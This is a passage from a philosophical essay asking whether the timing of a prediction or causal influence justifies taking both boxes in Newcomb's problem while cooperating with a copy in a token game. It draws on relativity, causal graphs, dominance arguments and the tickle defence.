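| During it | Take one box | Give the token | Take both boxes, keep the token | Take one box, give the token |
| After it | Take one box | Give the token | Take both boxes, keep the token | Take one box, give the token |

The timing rule yields the mixed pattern only when the prediction comes before the agent's choice and the copy's move does not. If the computer is so slow that its prediction comes after the choice, and the copy moved yesterday, the rule yields the opposite pattern, taking one box and keeping the token. The rule therefore separates fast computers from slow ones, not predictors from copies. Someone who took both boxes on Wednesday would have to change her mind if she learned that the computer had an older processor.

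She might not know which row of the table applies to her. Suppose the organiser tells both players that one of them moves at noon and the other at one o'clock, but gives neither a clock. A player who follows the timing rule can't decide whether to give her token until she finds out the time, even though she already knows the prizes and the reliability, and the time affects neither.

One step in Lewis's reduction was that the prediction need not come before the choice. Nozick had noted this in 1969, and Lewis had not seen anyone dispute it. Lewis explained that making the prediction early is a good way to ensure that the choice doesn't affect it, but not the only way. The sealed room is another. Lewis's case for taking both boxes therefore doesn't rest on the order of events. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, agree that the order is inessential as long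 as the contents of the box don't depend causally on the choice.

A defender of the timing rule could reply that even the slow computer's forecast is settled by Wednesday, since the scan exists and the computer only has to finish its work. But the template both players come from also exists before either of them moves. If an event is settled once its causes are in place, the copy's move is settled too, and the player should keep her token. Randomness in the copy might leave its move open, but one could build the same randomness into the computer.

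Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also conclude that the order makes no difference, using a model that contains no times. Let y be the agent's choice and g the prediction. The probability of any combination of the two can be written in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

They connect each equation with an interpretation of the problem. A character called Fearful uses the first, assuming that the predictor controls P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and that the agent controls only P(y). Fearful concludes that she should take one box. A character called Realist uses the second, assuming that the predictor controls P(g) and that the agent can make P(y | g) the same whatever the prediction was. Realist concludes that she should take both. These assumptions conflict unless the agent is certain to choose one particular way. Suppose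 the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever option she takes, and she is equally likely to take either. Then she takes one box 99% of the time when it predicts one-boxing, whereas Realist's assumption would require her to do so half the time.

Neither equation depends on whether y or g happens first, so Wolpert and Benford say their analysis still holds if the prediction follows the choice. They are right about the probabilities, but they also allow the later "prediction" to be a direct observation of what the agent did. In that case her choice causes the box to be full or empty, and a causal theorist would take one box. Wolpert and Benford regard causality as a controversial concept that the problem doesn't need, so their model treats a sealed computer the same as one that observes the choice. A causal theorist also doesn't have to reason like Realist, since she can accept that the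 choice and the prediction are correlated and deny only that one influences the other. The model therefore supports the view that correlation has no built-in direction in time, but it can't show that causation is irrelevant.

### A copy a light-year away

The timing rule also assumes there is always a fact about whether the copy has chosen yet. Suppose the player is on Earth and her copy is on a space station one light-year away, at rest relative to Earth. Both decide at the same moment according to synchronised clocks in the two places. A light signal from either would take a year to reach the other.

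According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about the order of two such events. If the events are simultaneous for one observer and a distance d apart, then for a second observer, moving at speed v along the line between them, they are separated by a time of

γ × v × d / c², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. For someone passing Earth towards the station at a tenth of the speed of light, the copy moves about 37 days before the player. For someone travelling in the opposite direction at the same speed, it moves about 37 days after her. Loewer, in *Two Accounts of Laws and Time*, puts the general point briefly: events too far apart for light to link them are neither in each other's past nor in each other's future.

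The timing rule therefore gives different answers for different observers. It says the player should keep her token if the copy has already moved and may give it if the copy has yet to move, but observers can disagree about which is the case. At this distance, even flying on an airliner at 250 metres a second shifts the time she assigns to the copy's move by about 26 seconds, so a player who went by her own reckoning would keep her token on a flight towards the copy and give it on a flight away. The flight changes neither her prizes nor her copy's reliability. The same difficulty arises if a predictor fills the opaque box a light-year away.

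The defender could define "already settled" without using anyone's clock, by counting only events from which light could have reached the player by the time she chooses. All observers agree about which events those are. But this definition gives a distant prediction the same status as a distant copy's move. It also doesn't explain why the player should hold settled events fixed but not the copy's move. Since nothing travels faster than light, she can't influence the distant copy's move any more than she can influence last year's weather. If she has to hold the weather fixed because she can't influence it, she should hold the copy's move fixed too. The defender hasn't given any other reason for holding the weather fixed.

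### A privileged present and an open future

Some philosophers would reject the conclusion drawn from relativity. Presentists hold that only the present exists. Growing-block theorists hold that the past and present exist but the future does not yet. Others hold that the present moves up a tree of possibilities, fixing the past as it goes. On any of these views, there might be a fact about whether the distant copy has moved, even though observers disagree. But relativity provides no experiment that would reveal it. There would then be a correct answer under the timing rule in every case, but a player a light-year from her copy could not find out what it was.

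More importantly, even if she did know, the copy's move wouldn't depend on hers just because there was not yet a fact about what it would do. Suppose someone is offered a lottery ticket, either alone or with $1,000. The draw is next week and its result is completely open. They should take the $1,000, because taking it won't affect the draw. Dominance therefore applies to unsettled events when the choice is irrelevant to them.

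A believer in the open future could add that the player's choice is evidence about the copy's move but not about the draw. That is true, but an evidential theorist says the choice is also evidence about the contents of a box that the predictor filled yesterday. The correlation would then justify giving the token whether or not the future is open.

Openness also probably can't explain what an agent controls. Price (2024), in *The Practical Arrow*, argues that the agent's viewpoint, as opposed to a mere spectator's, is crucial to understanding our sense that we control the future. If so, calling the future open partly means that it looks open to someone deciding what to do. A defender of the timing rule then can't use openness to establish which events an agent may treat as up to her, because part of what makes an event open is that she treats it as up to her.

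A built-in direction of time wouldn't settle the matter either. The philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that time passes, and that each point of space-time has a fundamental arrow towards its future. Loewer replies that such arrows would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the difference between what we can influence and what we can't. He imagines a world in which the arrows point one way while disorder increases the other way, and says that knowledge and influence would follow the direction of increasing disorder. Maudlin thinks Loewer begs the question by assuming that creatures whose lives ran against the arrows would have minds like ours.

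### Why people treat the past as fixed

Treating the past as fixed is nevertheless one of the most dependable habits people have, and a defender of the timing rule could say that Newcomb's problem gives no reason to abandon it. Whether that is right depends on why the habit works, and the fact that the past comes earlier is not enough to explain it. Mellor (1987), in *Fixed past, unfixed future*, points out that in Newton's theory of gravitation a planet's later positions determine its present position just as fully as its earlier ones do.

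In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) describes a chief who dances so that the young men of his tribe will be brave on a lion hunt. He keeps dancing after the hunt is over, while they are still on their way home. The natural objection is that the men have either been brave or not, so the dancing is either unnecessary or useless. Dummett compares this with a fatalist's argument during the bombing of London. The fatalist argues that either a bomb is going to kill you, and your precautions won't work, or it isn't, and you don't need them. The two arguments differ only in tense, so anyone who rejects the fatalist's needs a further reason to accept the one against the chief.

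Like the fatalist's argument, the two-boxer's begins with an either-or premise, "either the million is there or it isn't". The fatalist's argument fails because whether a bomb kills you depends partly on whether you take shelter. The two-boxer's argument has the same fault if, and only if, the contents of the box depend on the choice in the relevant way. Putting the premise in the present tense doesn't settle whether they do.

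People sometimes object that nobody can change the past. Ask Philosopher's *Bringing about the past* (2014) distinguishes this from the claim that nobody can bring about a past event. If the men were brave, the chief can't make it the case that they weren't. But he also can't stop what will happen tomorrow from happening, and he can still bring things about tomorrow. Likewise, the one-boxer doesn't claim that leaving the thousand fills an empty box.

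A more serious objection is that someone could test the chief's claim by bilking, which means finding out whether the men were brave, then stopping the chief from dancing if they were and making him dance if they weren't. If this can be done every time, his dancing will soon no longer go with their bravery. Dummett's answer restricts what the person acting can know. He applied the same thought to prayers about the past. A father might pray that a radio announcer had wrongly left his son off a list of survivors, but he would stop once he was convinced there had been no mistake. Futility Closet's *Asking Back* (2012) points out the odd consequence that only a person in doubt can obtain such favours. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees with Dummett that bringing about the past is no more problematic in principle than bringing about the future, but denies that the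 agent has to be ignorant.

The opaque box keeps the agent in doubt in this way. If she could look inside and then choose freely, she could take both boxes whenever she saw the million, making the prediction wrong. Similarly, a player who gets a reliable report of her copy's move can choose differently, whether the copy moved yesterday or will move tomorrow. So the correlation in both games depends on the agent's ignorance. This doesn't show that she causes the prediction or the copy's move, since a correlation that survives bilking may still have a common cause.

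Dummett's discussion leaves open why we usually can't do what the chief is trying to do. Albert, in *Time and Chance*, looks for the answer in statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large objects by assigning probabilities to the arrangements of their particles. The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. If we used only those laws, the present visible state of the world, and a uniform spread of probability over the arrangements compatible with it, we would correctly expect a half-melted ice cube to go on melting, but we would also wrongly conclude that it was probably more melted five minutes ago. Albert therefore adds the past-hypothesis, that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy (roughly, very low disorder), but no corresponding hypothesis about how the universe ends.

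Albert illustrates the consequences with billiard balls on a frictionless table. Ball 5 is at rest now, and we know that it was moving ten seconds ago. It must have hit something in between, whatever the other balls are doing. Its present state is therefore a record of a collision, because we also know its earlier state. Whether it will be in a collision during the next ten seconds depends on all the balls, and a small change to ball 12 now could make the difference. In Albert's terms, ball 5's future has many "causal handles", while its recent past has only one, ball 5 itself.

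In the world at large, the past-hypothesis plays the same role as the knowledge that ball 5 was moving. A small difference in the position of the US president's finger can determine whether there is a nuclear explosion in two minutes, but no difference in its position corresponds to a difference in whether there was one two minutes ago. For the past to differ in that way, the present records and memories of the explosion would also have to differ, and nobody controls those directly by moving a finger.

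Loewer turns this account into a test for influence. Let d be a decision, which takes place in a small region of the agent's brain, and let S be the exact state of everything outside that region at the same time. Then d positively influences an event X if

P(X | d & S) > P(X | not-d & S).

Where someone went on holiday last year, Paris or London, fails the test because her photographs and credit card receipts are part of S. Given S, a decision she makes now adds no information about where she went. Philosophers say that the records screen off the decision from the past event. Next year's holiday has left no records yet, so her decision can still make a difference to it.

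In Newcomb's problem, if the million is in the opaque box, the banknotes are part of S. Given S, the probability that the box is full is then 1 whether the agent takes one box or two, so her choice has no influence on it. By the same test, a player's choice has no influence on the copy's move. If the copy has already moved, its token is part of S. If it moves tomorrow, its brain is part of S today, and under the deterministic laws that Loewer assumes, S fixes what the copy will do unless something from the player reaches it in the meantime. The account that best explains why we can't influence the past therefore gives no support to treating a later copy differently from an earlier prediction.

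It doesn't settle the dispute with the evidential theorist either, because the agent doesn't know S. She can't see the banknotes, so for her the choice is still evidence about them. In ordinary life we have two reasons to ignore the past when deciding what to do. We can't influence it, and we can learn almost nothing about it from our choices that we couldn't learn better from records. These reasons nearly always hold together, so we rarely need to ask which one justifies the habit. In Newcomb's problem the agent can't influence the prediction, but her choice is strong evidence about it. The habit's success when both reasons hold doesn't show that we should keep it when only one does.

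Fernandes (2013), in *Time, Flies, and Why We Can't Control the Past*, criticizes Albert's account using a case in which an agent's acts are reliably correlated with several present and past events. Albert thinks that any influence we have on the past is useless to us because we can't knowingly exploit it, but Fernandes argues that Albert's account implies that the agent in this case controls the past. To avoid this result, Fernandes appeals to deliberation, arguing that a person counts as an agent only if her evidence leaves her decision undetermined when she makes it. In a world with a past-hypothesis, this means that deliberation typically comes before decision, and the agent then can't use correlations with the past to control it.

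If Fernandes is right, the records alone don't explain why we can't control the past, and we also need facts about what an agent can know while she deliberates. In later work on time travel, Fernandes (2020) proposes a way of evaluating "if I did this, that would happen" that treats earlier and later times alike. It holds fixed whatever the agent has evidence of independently of her decision. By that standard, the fact that the prediction came first is not in itself a reason to hold the contents of the box fixed. In the usual story, the agent has no evidence about the contents apart from evidence about what she will choose.

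Lewis also didn't want to build a direction of time into statements of this kind, because that would rule out backward causation by definition. He hoped to derive the direction from the contingent fact that events leave many separate traces after them and few before. Elga argued in 2001 that this derivation fails for many irreversible processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* treats it as an open question whether the direction of entropy explains the other differences between past and future. These accounts disagree about what explains the fixity of the past, but their disagreement gives little support to the timing rule, because they all look for the explanation in something other than the bare fact that the past is earlier.

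### Backward causation and time travel

Causes ordinarily come before their effects, so it is hard to tell whether someone who holds the past fixed is responding to time or to causation. Backward causation would separate the two. Suppose a device sends news of the agent's choice back to the previous day, garbling it 1% of the time, and the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. The prediction still comes before the choice, but taking one box would now very probably cause the box to be full. A causal theorist would then calculate the same values as an evidential theorist and take one box.

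The timing rule still requires the agent to take both boxes, because the predictor filled the box or left it empty yesterday. So here the rule conflicts with both causal and evidential theory. Its defender could say that an event isn't settled while the agent can still influence it. That would be a sensible amendment, but "settled" would then mean "beyond the agent's influence", and the copy's move is also beyond the player's influence, whenever it happens.

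Wolpert and Benford report that some philosophers think a perfect predictor would have to be a kind of time machine, and that Nozick excluded this by requiring only high accuracy. Newcomb himself, who would have taken only the opaque box and asked why anyone would fight a godlike being, co-wrote a paper on time machines that use tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. But accuracy is a poor guide to whether a predictor uses backward causation, so anyone who wants to exclude backward causation has to stipulate that there is none. A time machine could be unreliable, like the device that garbles messages, and a computer working from a complete scan could be perfect without receiving anything from the future.

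In some time travel cases, too, the event that the agent seems unable to influence lies in the future. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss one from the philosopher Nikk Effingham. His future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change what happens, so war looks likely. But the visit would also be consistent with there being no war if someone used torture or hypnosis to make Effingham believe that there had been one, poisoned him with polonium and sent him back. Everyone else would then live. Effingham thinks that it is rational to do this.

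The war, if there is one, is still in the future, so under the timing rule someone deciding whether to poison Effingham need not hold it fixed and may treat the poisoning as a way of avoiding the war. But the poisoning seems only to give the visitor's symptoms and testimony a different cause, not to stop anyone from launching a missile. Someone who doubts for this reason that torture would help won't change her mind when reminded that the war hasn't happened yet.

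The participants in this debate also argue about causation rather than timing. Effingham believes that in time-travel cases, causal theorists have causal reasons to act as evidential theorists do. Huw Price claims more generally that cases of foreknowledge reveal a fault in causal decision theory. Bourne and Caddick Bourne say that both rely on the view that causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. They reply that a causal theorist can consistently reject this view and go on recommending the equivalent of two-boxing, even when time travellers bring her news of the future.

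### What an early prediction rules out

The order of events changes neither the causal nor the evidential calculation in either game if causation and reliability are held constant. But in practice an agent is rarely certain about causation, and the order of events is good evidence about it. If she chooses on Wednesday and the machine filled the box on Tuesday, she can be confident that her choice didn't affect the contents, even if she has no idea how the predictor works. If the machine instead fills the box on Thursday, she has to trust that nobody told it what she chose.

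Her doubts can matter a great deal. Let c be the probability that a late "prediction" is really an observation of her choice. For a causal theorist, taking one box is then better by

c × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so she should take one box if c is greater than 0.1%. A one-in-five-hundred suspicion that the computer is spying on her makes one-boxing worth $1,000 more. The late prediction has changed her decision, but only by raising the chance that her choice causes what is in the box.

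A player may also suspect that a copy that moves later will find out what she did and imitate her. If c is now the probability of this, giving the token is better for a causal theorist by c × $200 − $100, which is positive only if c is above 50%. A player who believes that it is can consistently give her token and take both boxes from a predictor who finished yesterday. But she is no longer playing the copy version, because she expects her copy to respond to her move, as the figure in the mirror does.

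## Does causal influence separate the two games, and why should it guide choice?

A causal theorist cares whether the player's choice influences the copy's move, not when the copy moves. It does in some versions of the mirror game but not in others. Causation can therefore justify some differences in treatment that timing cannot, but it remains to be seen whether it justifies the mixed pattern.

### The causal verdicts

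In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky says that a causal theorist works out an option's consequences by imagining the universe at the moment she acts, changing only her physical act, and running the laws of physics forwards from there. Changing her act doesn't move the banknotes in Newcomb's problem or affect the copy's brain and token in the other room, so the copy makes the same move whatever she does.

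In the reflection and program versions, changing the player's act also changes her opponent's move. The table below assumes that the imitator follows the player 99% of the time and that the program always gives the same output. As before, p is the probability that the opaque box is full and q the probability that the copy gives.

| Case | Does the choice influence the forecast or the other move? | Taking one box, or giving | Taking both boxes, or keeping | Causal verdict |
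|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Take both boxes |
| Reflection version | Yes, the imitator follows it | $198 | $102 | Give |
| Copy version | No | $200 × q | $200 × q + $100 | Keep |
| Program version | Yes, one program makes both moves | $200 | $100 | Write a program that gives |

Causal influence separates Newcomb's problem from the reflection and program versions of the mirror game. Someone who pictures the mirror game in either of those ways can cooperate in it and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They follow the same rule in both games, judging every option by its effects, and many ordinary decisions support that rule.

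But the same causal differences can arise with boxes. Suppose the predictor watches the agent's hand and fills the box a moment later, misreading her once in a hundred times. Or suppose she writes a program, the predictor runs it to see how many boxes it takes, and the program then chooses for her. In both cases her action causally affects whether the box is full, so a causal theorist would take one box in the first case and write a program that takes one in the second. Causal theory treats cases differently according to how a match is produced, and it has no special rule for copies. Someone who gives her token to a separate copy but takes both boxes from the usual predictor therefore needs a further reason, which might lie in how she models the copy.

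### Which variable does a decision set?

Causal theorists often use causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another represents direct influence. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which removes the arrows leading into it. The intervention can change variables downstream of it but not those upstream.

Minding Our Way illustrates this with a fortune teller who reliably reads people's destinies from their palms. Someone is considering surgery to give herself a luckier palm. A good destiny is worth $100 to her and a bad one $10, she thinks them equally likely, and the surgery costs $10. Surgery would change the fortune she hears but would not affect her destiny. Having it is worth (0.5 × $90) + (0.5 × $0) = $45, while leaving her palm alone is worth (0.5 × $100) + (0.5 × $10) = $55. An evidential theorist agrees, because deciding to have surgery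 is no evidence of a good destiny, so the example explains the method without favouring either theory.

In the copy version, arrows lead from the template to both players' moves. Intervening on the player's move removes the arrow from the template to that move and leaves the copy's move unchanged, so keeping is worth $100 more than giving. Intervening on the template changes both moves, so giving yields $200 and keeping yields $100.

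MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, find this ambiguity in a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with the same source code. The code compiles into a policy for each player, a rule that fixes what the player does. We can read an intervention on one player's policy as changing only the physical result of compiling the code in her case, which leaves her twin's policy as it was, or as changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes her twin's policy too. They call a model that uses the second reading "logical-causal".

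An experiment could support the physical model. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which someone finds agents similar to the decision maker, randomly assigns them acts and records what they receive. The assignment has to come from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen it. With tokens, the organiser would make a thousand pairs of copies and flip a coin to assign each red player's move. The green players would choose as they would have anyway, so red players assigned "give" would get a token from the other room no more often than those assigned "keep". If the organiser instead edited the templates at random before copying them, each edit would change both players in a pair.

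Both sides can accept both results. They disagree about which trial is more like making a decision. A causal theorist holds that the template is in the player's past and that she can now set only her own move. An opponent replies that a coin toss isn't a decision. On this view, the player decides by running the process that the template gave her, and her copy runs it too, so imagining a different result in her room alone means imagining that the process broke down there. Soares similarly objects on Minding Our Way that a theorist who overwrites one player's move neglects the fact that the two moves must be equal. The logical-causal model keeps the two moves equal, but MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would discover what follows from changing a computation everywhere at once.

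Drawing an arrow from the player's move to the copy's doesn't avoid the problem. The arrow would imply that the copy's move changes when a coin sets the player's, and the trial with coins would show that it doesn't. The moves can be correlated without the arrow, because leaving it out rules out only direct influence, and the common template already accounts for the correlation.

Intervening on the template, even if legitimate, supports the mixed pattern only if no similar intervention is legitimate in Newcomb's problem. But Newcomb's problem also has a common cause. One of MacDermott and colleagues' graphs of it includes the agent's predisposition to take one box or two, with arrows to both the forecast and the choice. Intervening on that predisposition changes what is in the box.

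| What the agent is supposed to set | Newcomb's problem | Copy version |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | Take both boxes | Keep |
| The common cause (her predisposition, or the template) | Take one box | Give |
| Her own policy, physically understood | Take one box | Keep |

To get the mixed pattern, she would have to set the template when she faces the copy but only her act when she faces the predictor, and nothing in the graphs justifies that switch.

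The causal theory in the last row of the table does treat the games differently, but its choices are the opposite of the mixed pattern. MacDermott and colleagues call it updateless causal decision theory. An agent who follows it chooses a policy by its physical effects, without first taking account of what she has observed. In their graph for Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on her policy, so a one-boxing policy fills the box, and she one-boxes. In the game between twins, both policies come from the same source code and neither influences the other, so she defects.

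This contrast also depends on how the match comes about. If the predictor worked by compiling the agent's source code a second time, the forecast and her policy would have a common cause, and the same theory would recommend two-boxing. If the organiser made the copy by scanning the player's finished policy, her policy would cause the copy's, and the theory would recommend giving. A defender of the mixed pattern could therefore reverse the usual verdicts by changing how the forecast and the copy are produced, but she would then be distinguishing those methods rather than the two games.

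### Why dominance needs a condition

Even if the player sets only her own move, she shouldn't necessarily ignore the evidence it gives about her copy. The case for ignoring that evidence usually begins with dominance, and Leslie's example of an actor in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* shows how dominance reasoning can go wrong.

A prisoner and an actor who is trying to imitate him each have two buttons, CONFESS and DON'T. If both push DON'T, the prisoner gains a million minutes of freedom, or nearly two years. If both push CONFESS, he gains a thousand minutes, which is less than 17 hours. If only the prisoner confesses, he gains both amounts, and if only the actor confesses, the prisoner gains nothing. In a table with a column for each of the actor's buttons, CONFESS looks a thousand minutes better in every column. But the actor is copying the prisoner, so a prisoner who confesses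 will almost certainly lose the million minutes. Leslie remarks that anyone who trusts the table will spend much longer in prison.

The table wrongly treats the actor's button as a state of the world, although the prisoner influences which button the actor pushes. Suppose the actor pushes the wrong button 8% of the time, whatever the prisoner does. A causal theorist can instead use whether the actor pushes the wrong button as the state.

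| | Actor copies correctly (92%) | Actor slips (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push DON'T | 1,000,000 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Push CONFESS | 1,000 minutes | 1,001,000 minutes |

Neither button is now better in both columns, so dominance doesn't apply. DON'T averages 920,000 minutes and CONFESS averages 81,000. If the actor slips 49% of the time, DON'T is still better, by 510,000 minutes to 491,000.

One could draw the same table for a separate copy, with columns for "the copy matches me" and "the copy doesn't match me", and dominance would disappear from that game too. A causal theorist objects that these columns aren't independent of the player's act. The player can't affect the copy's move, so her own move determines whether the two match. The causal theorist would instead use the columns "the copy gives" and "the copy keeps", where keeping dominates. An evidential theorist rejects those columns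 because the chance that the copy gives varies with the player's act, while the chance of a match is 99% whatever she does. Both accept that dominance needs states independent of the act, but they disagree about whether that independence must be causal or probabilistic.

Leslie thinks the actor's case settles what to do against a replica. The prisoner faces a computer model of himself, on a screen that looks like a mirror. He sticks out his tongue, waves his arms and lunges at a button while pretending to blow his nose, and the figure on the screen does the same each time. He doesn't cause its movements, but Leslie says he "quasi-causes" them, because if he pushes a button, the replica will push it too. Since quasi-causation guarantees results just as well as causation does, Leslie sees no more reason to confess in front of the replica than in front of the actor. This is persuasive if the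 prisoner cares only whether a result is guaranteed. A causal theorist also cares whether he brings the result about. The actor's case can't show that this is a mistake, because there the prisoner both guarantees the actor's move and brings it about.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper's causal theory of 1978 makes the restriction on dominance explicit. Applied to the boxes, the argument runs:

1. The agent's choice does not influence whether the opaque box is full.
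2. Whether it is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
3. If one option is better than another in every state, and the choice between them doesn't influence which state obtains, the first option is the rational one.
4. So she should take both boxes.

The first two steps are part of the story, and they remain true if a copy that gives replaces the full box and $100 replaces the $1,000, so the argument depends on the third. Gibbard and Harper can derive the third step from the conditionals whose probabilities they use as weights, such as "if I took both boxes, the opaque box would be full". Since the player's choice has no influence on the contents, this conditional and "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full" are both true if the box is full and false if it is empty. Both therefore have probability p, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. An evidential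 theorist uses different weights, so she rejects both the derivation and the third step.

The derivation also requires a particular reading of "if". People can naturally say "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it", or "if I gave my token, so would my copy". On that reading, Gibbard and Harper's formula would recommend one-boxing and giving. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that such conditionals sometimes fail to track the relevant causal relations and are therefore a poor foundation for causal theory. The blog post *Why would you do that?* shows that one can share this kind of worry and remain a two-boxer. Its author thinks two-boxing is clearly right and is unimpressed by the supposed counterexamples to causal theory, but is unsure exactly how to spell the theory out.

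Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* builds the causal condition into the decision rule. An agent judges an option by considering possible worlds in which she takes it and every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect is the same as in the actual world. Those facts include the contents of the box and the copy's move. This avoids the trouble with "if", but it doesn't give an evidential theorist a reason to hold those facts fixed when the agent's own choice is excellent evidence about them. Two-boxers have tried to supply one with examples.

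### The friend who can see inside

In one of these examples, the back of the opaque box is made of glass and a friend is standing behind it. The friend wants the agent to get as much money as possible but isn't allowed to speak. Whether she sees the million or an empty box, she hopes the agent will take both boxes, because the agent will then leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or with $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent can work out this advice without knowing what her friend sees. It seems perverse for the agent to ignore advice she knows a better-informed friend would give.

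In the token game, if the friend could see whether the copy had given its token to the organiser, she would hope in either case that the player kept her own token. If the player faced an imitator instead, the friend would have nothing to see until the player moved, and she would hope that the player gave her token. The friend's wishes therefore match the causal verdicts in every version, so someone who takes both boxes on her advice should also keep her token against a copy.

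An evidential theorist can agree with what the friend wants. Once an agent knows what is in the box, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so MacDermott and colleagues list evidential theory as two-boxing when both boxes are transparent. The dispute is about an agent who hasn't looked and knows only that her friend has information that would make two-boxing right for anyone who had it.

The argument therefore needs the principle that one should do whatever one knows a better-informed well-wisher would want. Without restriction, this principle is false. Suppose Schwarz's student is deciding whether to study for an exam, and the friend can foresee the result. Whether the friend sees a pass or a fail, she hopes the student will enjoy herself instead of studying. The student can predict this but should still study, because what the friend sees depends on whether she does. A defender of the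 argument can exclude this case by requiring that the agent's choice have no influence on what the friend sees. But an evidential theorist can instead require that the choice be no evidence about what the friend sees, which excludes both the exam and the friend behind the box. Choosing between these restrictions therefore raises the same dispute as the condition on dominance.

The example still makes two-boxing more attractive, because it draws attention to the banknotes that the friend either sees or doesn't see. Asking how the friend feels before she looks has the opposite effect. She would be delighted to hear that the agent was about to take one box, since that would almost certainly mean a million. A causal theorist replies that welcoming news is different from advising someone to produce it. That is true in general, but evidential and causal theorists disagree precisely about whether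 an agent with no better information than the friend had before looking should choose the act the friend would welcome hearing about.

### Acts that are only symptoms

A better-known argument uses medical cases. Suppose a gene causes some people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Half the population carries the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 30% get cancer. Of the non-carriers, 20% smoke and 2% get cancer. Smokers then have a 24.4% chance of cancer and non-smokers a 7.6% chance, even though giving up would prevent no cancers. Should someone who enjoys smoking abstain?

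Most people who consider the case think she should not abstain, and Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls abstaining irrational. It would deprive her of a pleasure without changing her genes. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* quotes a version from Yudkowsky in which chewing gum is good for the throat, but choosing to chew it is evidence of a gene that causes throat abscesses. This version helps readers who can't forget that real cigarettes are dangerous. In both versions, someone who simply compares the two groups and copies the healthier one seems to treat a symptom as a cause. The causal theorist says that a one-boxer makes the same mistake, because taking one box is only a symptom of the state that led the predictor to fill that box.

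Ellery Eells defended evidential theory in 1982 with the tickle defence. The gene presumably influences her choice only by giving her a craving, the "tickle", which she can notice before she decides. Suppose that, given the craving, she has an 80% chance of carrying the gene, and that among people with this craving, those who smoke are no more likely to be carriers than those who abstain. Her chance of cancer is then 24.4% whether or not she smokes. The craving is evidence that she carries the gene, but her choice adds no further evidence, so an evidential theorist can also choose to smoke.

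Vassend points out that, to a causal theorist, this amounts to holding a confounder fixed. A confounder is a variable that makes an act and an outcome correlate even though the act doesn't cause the outcome. Fixing the gene would remove the correlation between smoking and cancer, and so does fixing the craving, which lies on the path from the gene to smoking. He sees the same strategy in Richard Jeffrey's proposal that an agent in Newcomb's problem should evaluate her options assuming she has already decided on one of them. On this view, a sophisticated evidential theorist reproduces causal verdicts by holding the right variable fixed.

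The defence would fail if the gene also affected how people responded to a craving and they couldn't detect this by introspection. Smoking would then remain evidence of the gene even for someone who knew her own desires, and an evidential theorist would have to advise abstaining. The evidential theorist could reply that the case is so strange that our intuitions about real smokers no longer apply, but a causal theorist will see no reason to change the verdict.

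The tickle defence also fails to separate the two games. Suppose the predictor only read a questionnaire about the agent's attitude to money. If the agent knows how she answered, her choice may give her no further evidence about the forecast, and evidential theory then recommends two-boxing. Similarly, if a rough copy shares only her general inclinations and she knows what they are, her choice may give her no further evidence about its move, and she should keep her token. But no initial inclination reveals how a complicated deliberation will end. A predictor who simulated her whole deliberation, or a copy that repeats it, would go through every late change of mind too, so her final choice is still evidence about the forecast or the copy's move.

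An evidential theorist could therefore give to an exact copy but take both boxes from the predictor with the questionnaire. What matters to her is how likely each is to match her choice, given everything she knows about herself. That likelihood differs greatly between the copy and the predictor, even if an outsider would find them equally accurate.

Leslie has a reply to the smoking case that doesn't depend on cravings. Suppose identical twins share a gene that inclines them to smoke. He accepts that one twin's smoking quasi-causes the other to smoke, at least imperfectly, but denies that it quasi-causes the other to have the gene or the disease. His rule is that quasi-causation holds between behaviours with similar causes and never extends to those causes. On this rule, smoking gives no reason to worry about the gene, but giving a token is a reason to expect one from a copy.

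The rule also covers a predictor who uses a replica. Taking the thousand quasi-causes the replica to take its thousand, which causes the predictor to leave the box empty. A Leslie-style one-boxer can therefore smoke without inconsistency. However, the rule gives no reason to one-box if the predictor forecasts the choice from a gene. So it allows someone to cooperate with a copy and take both boxes from the gene-based predictor, but it still recommends one-boxing when the predictor runs a replica. A defender would also have to explain why a guaranteed match between two effects should matter to an agent when an equally reliable connection with their cause shouldn't. Leslie regards the second connection as illusory, but the statistics are equally good in both cases.

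### Leaving a computer alone

Vassend argues for causal decision theory without using Newcomb problems. Suppose your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should obviously leave it alone, seemingly because doing so won't affect how likely it is to work (Claim 1), while interfering will make it less likely to work (Claim 2). According to Vassend, evidential decision theory can't accept both claims.

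Vassend uses a small system to make the claims precise. Two parts, U and X, can each be in one of two positions, and the system works only when their positions match. U is in each position about half the time, and X usually follows it. Vassend leaves the exact figures open, but if X matches U 90% of the time, the system works 90% of the time when left alone. Anyone who forces X into one position breaks its connection with U, and the parts match only half the time. For a causal theorist, leaving the system alone is an intervention that changes nothing. The probability that the system works therefore stays at 90% if it is left alone and falls to 50% if X is forced, so both claims are true.

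An evidential theorist has to express the claims as conditional probabilities. Let E be the event that the system works. Claim 1 becomes

P(E | leave it alone) = P(E),

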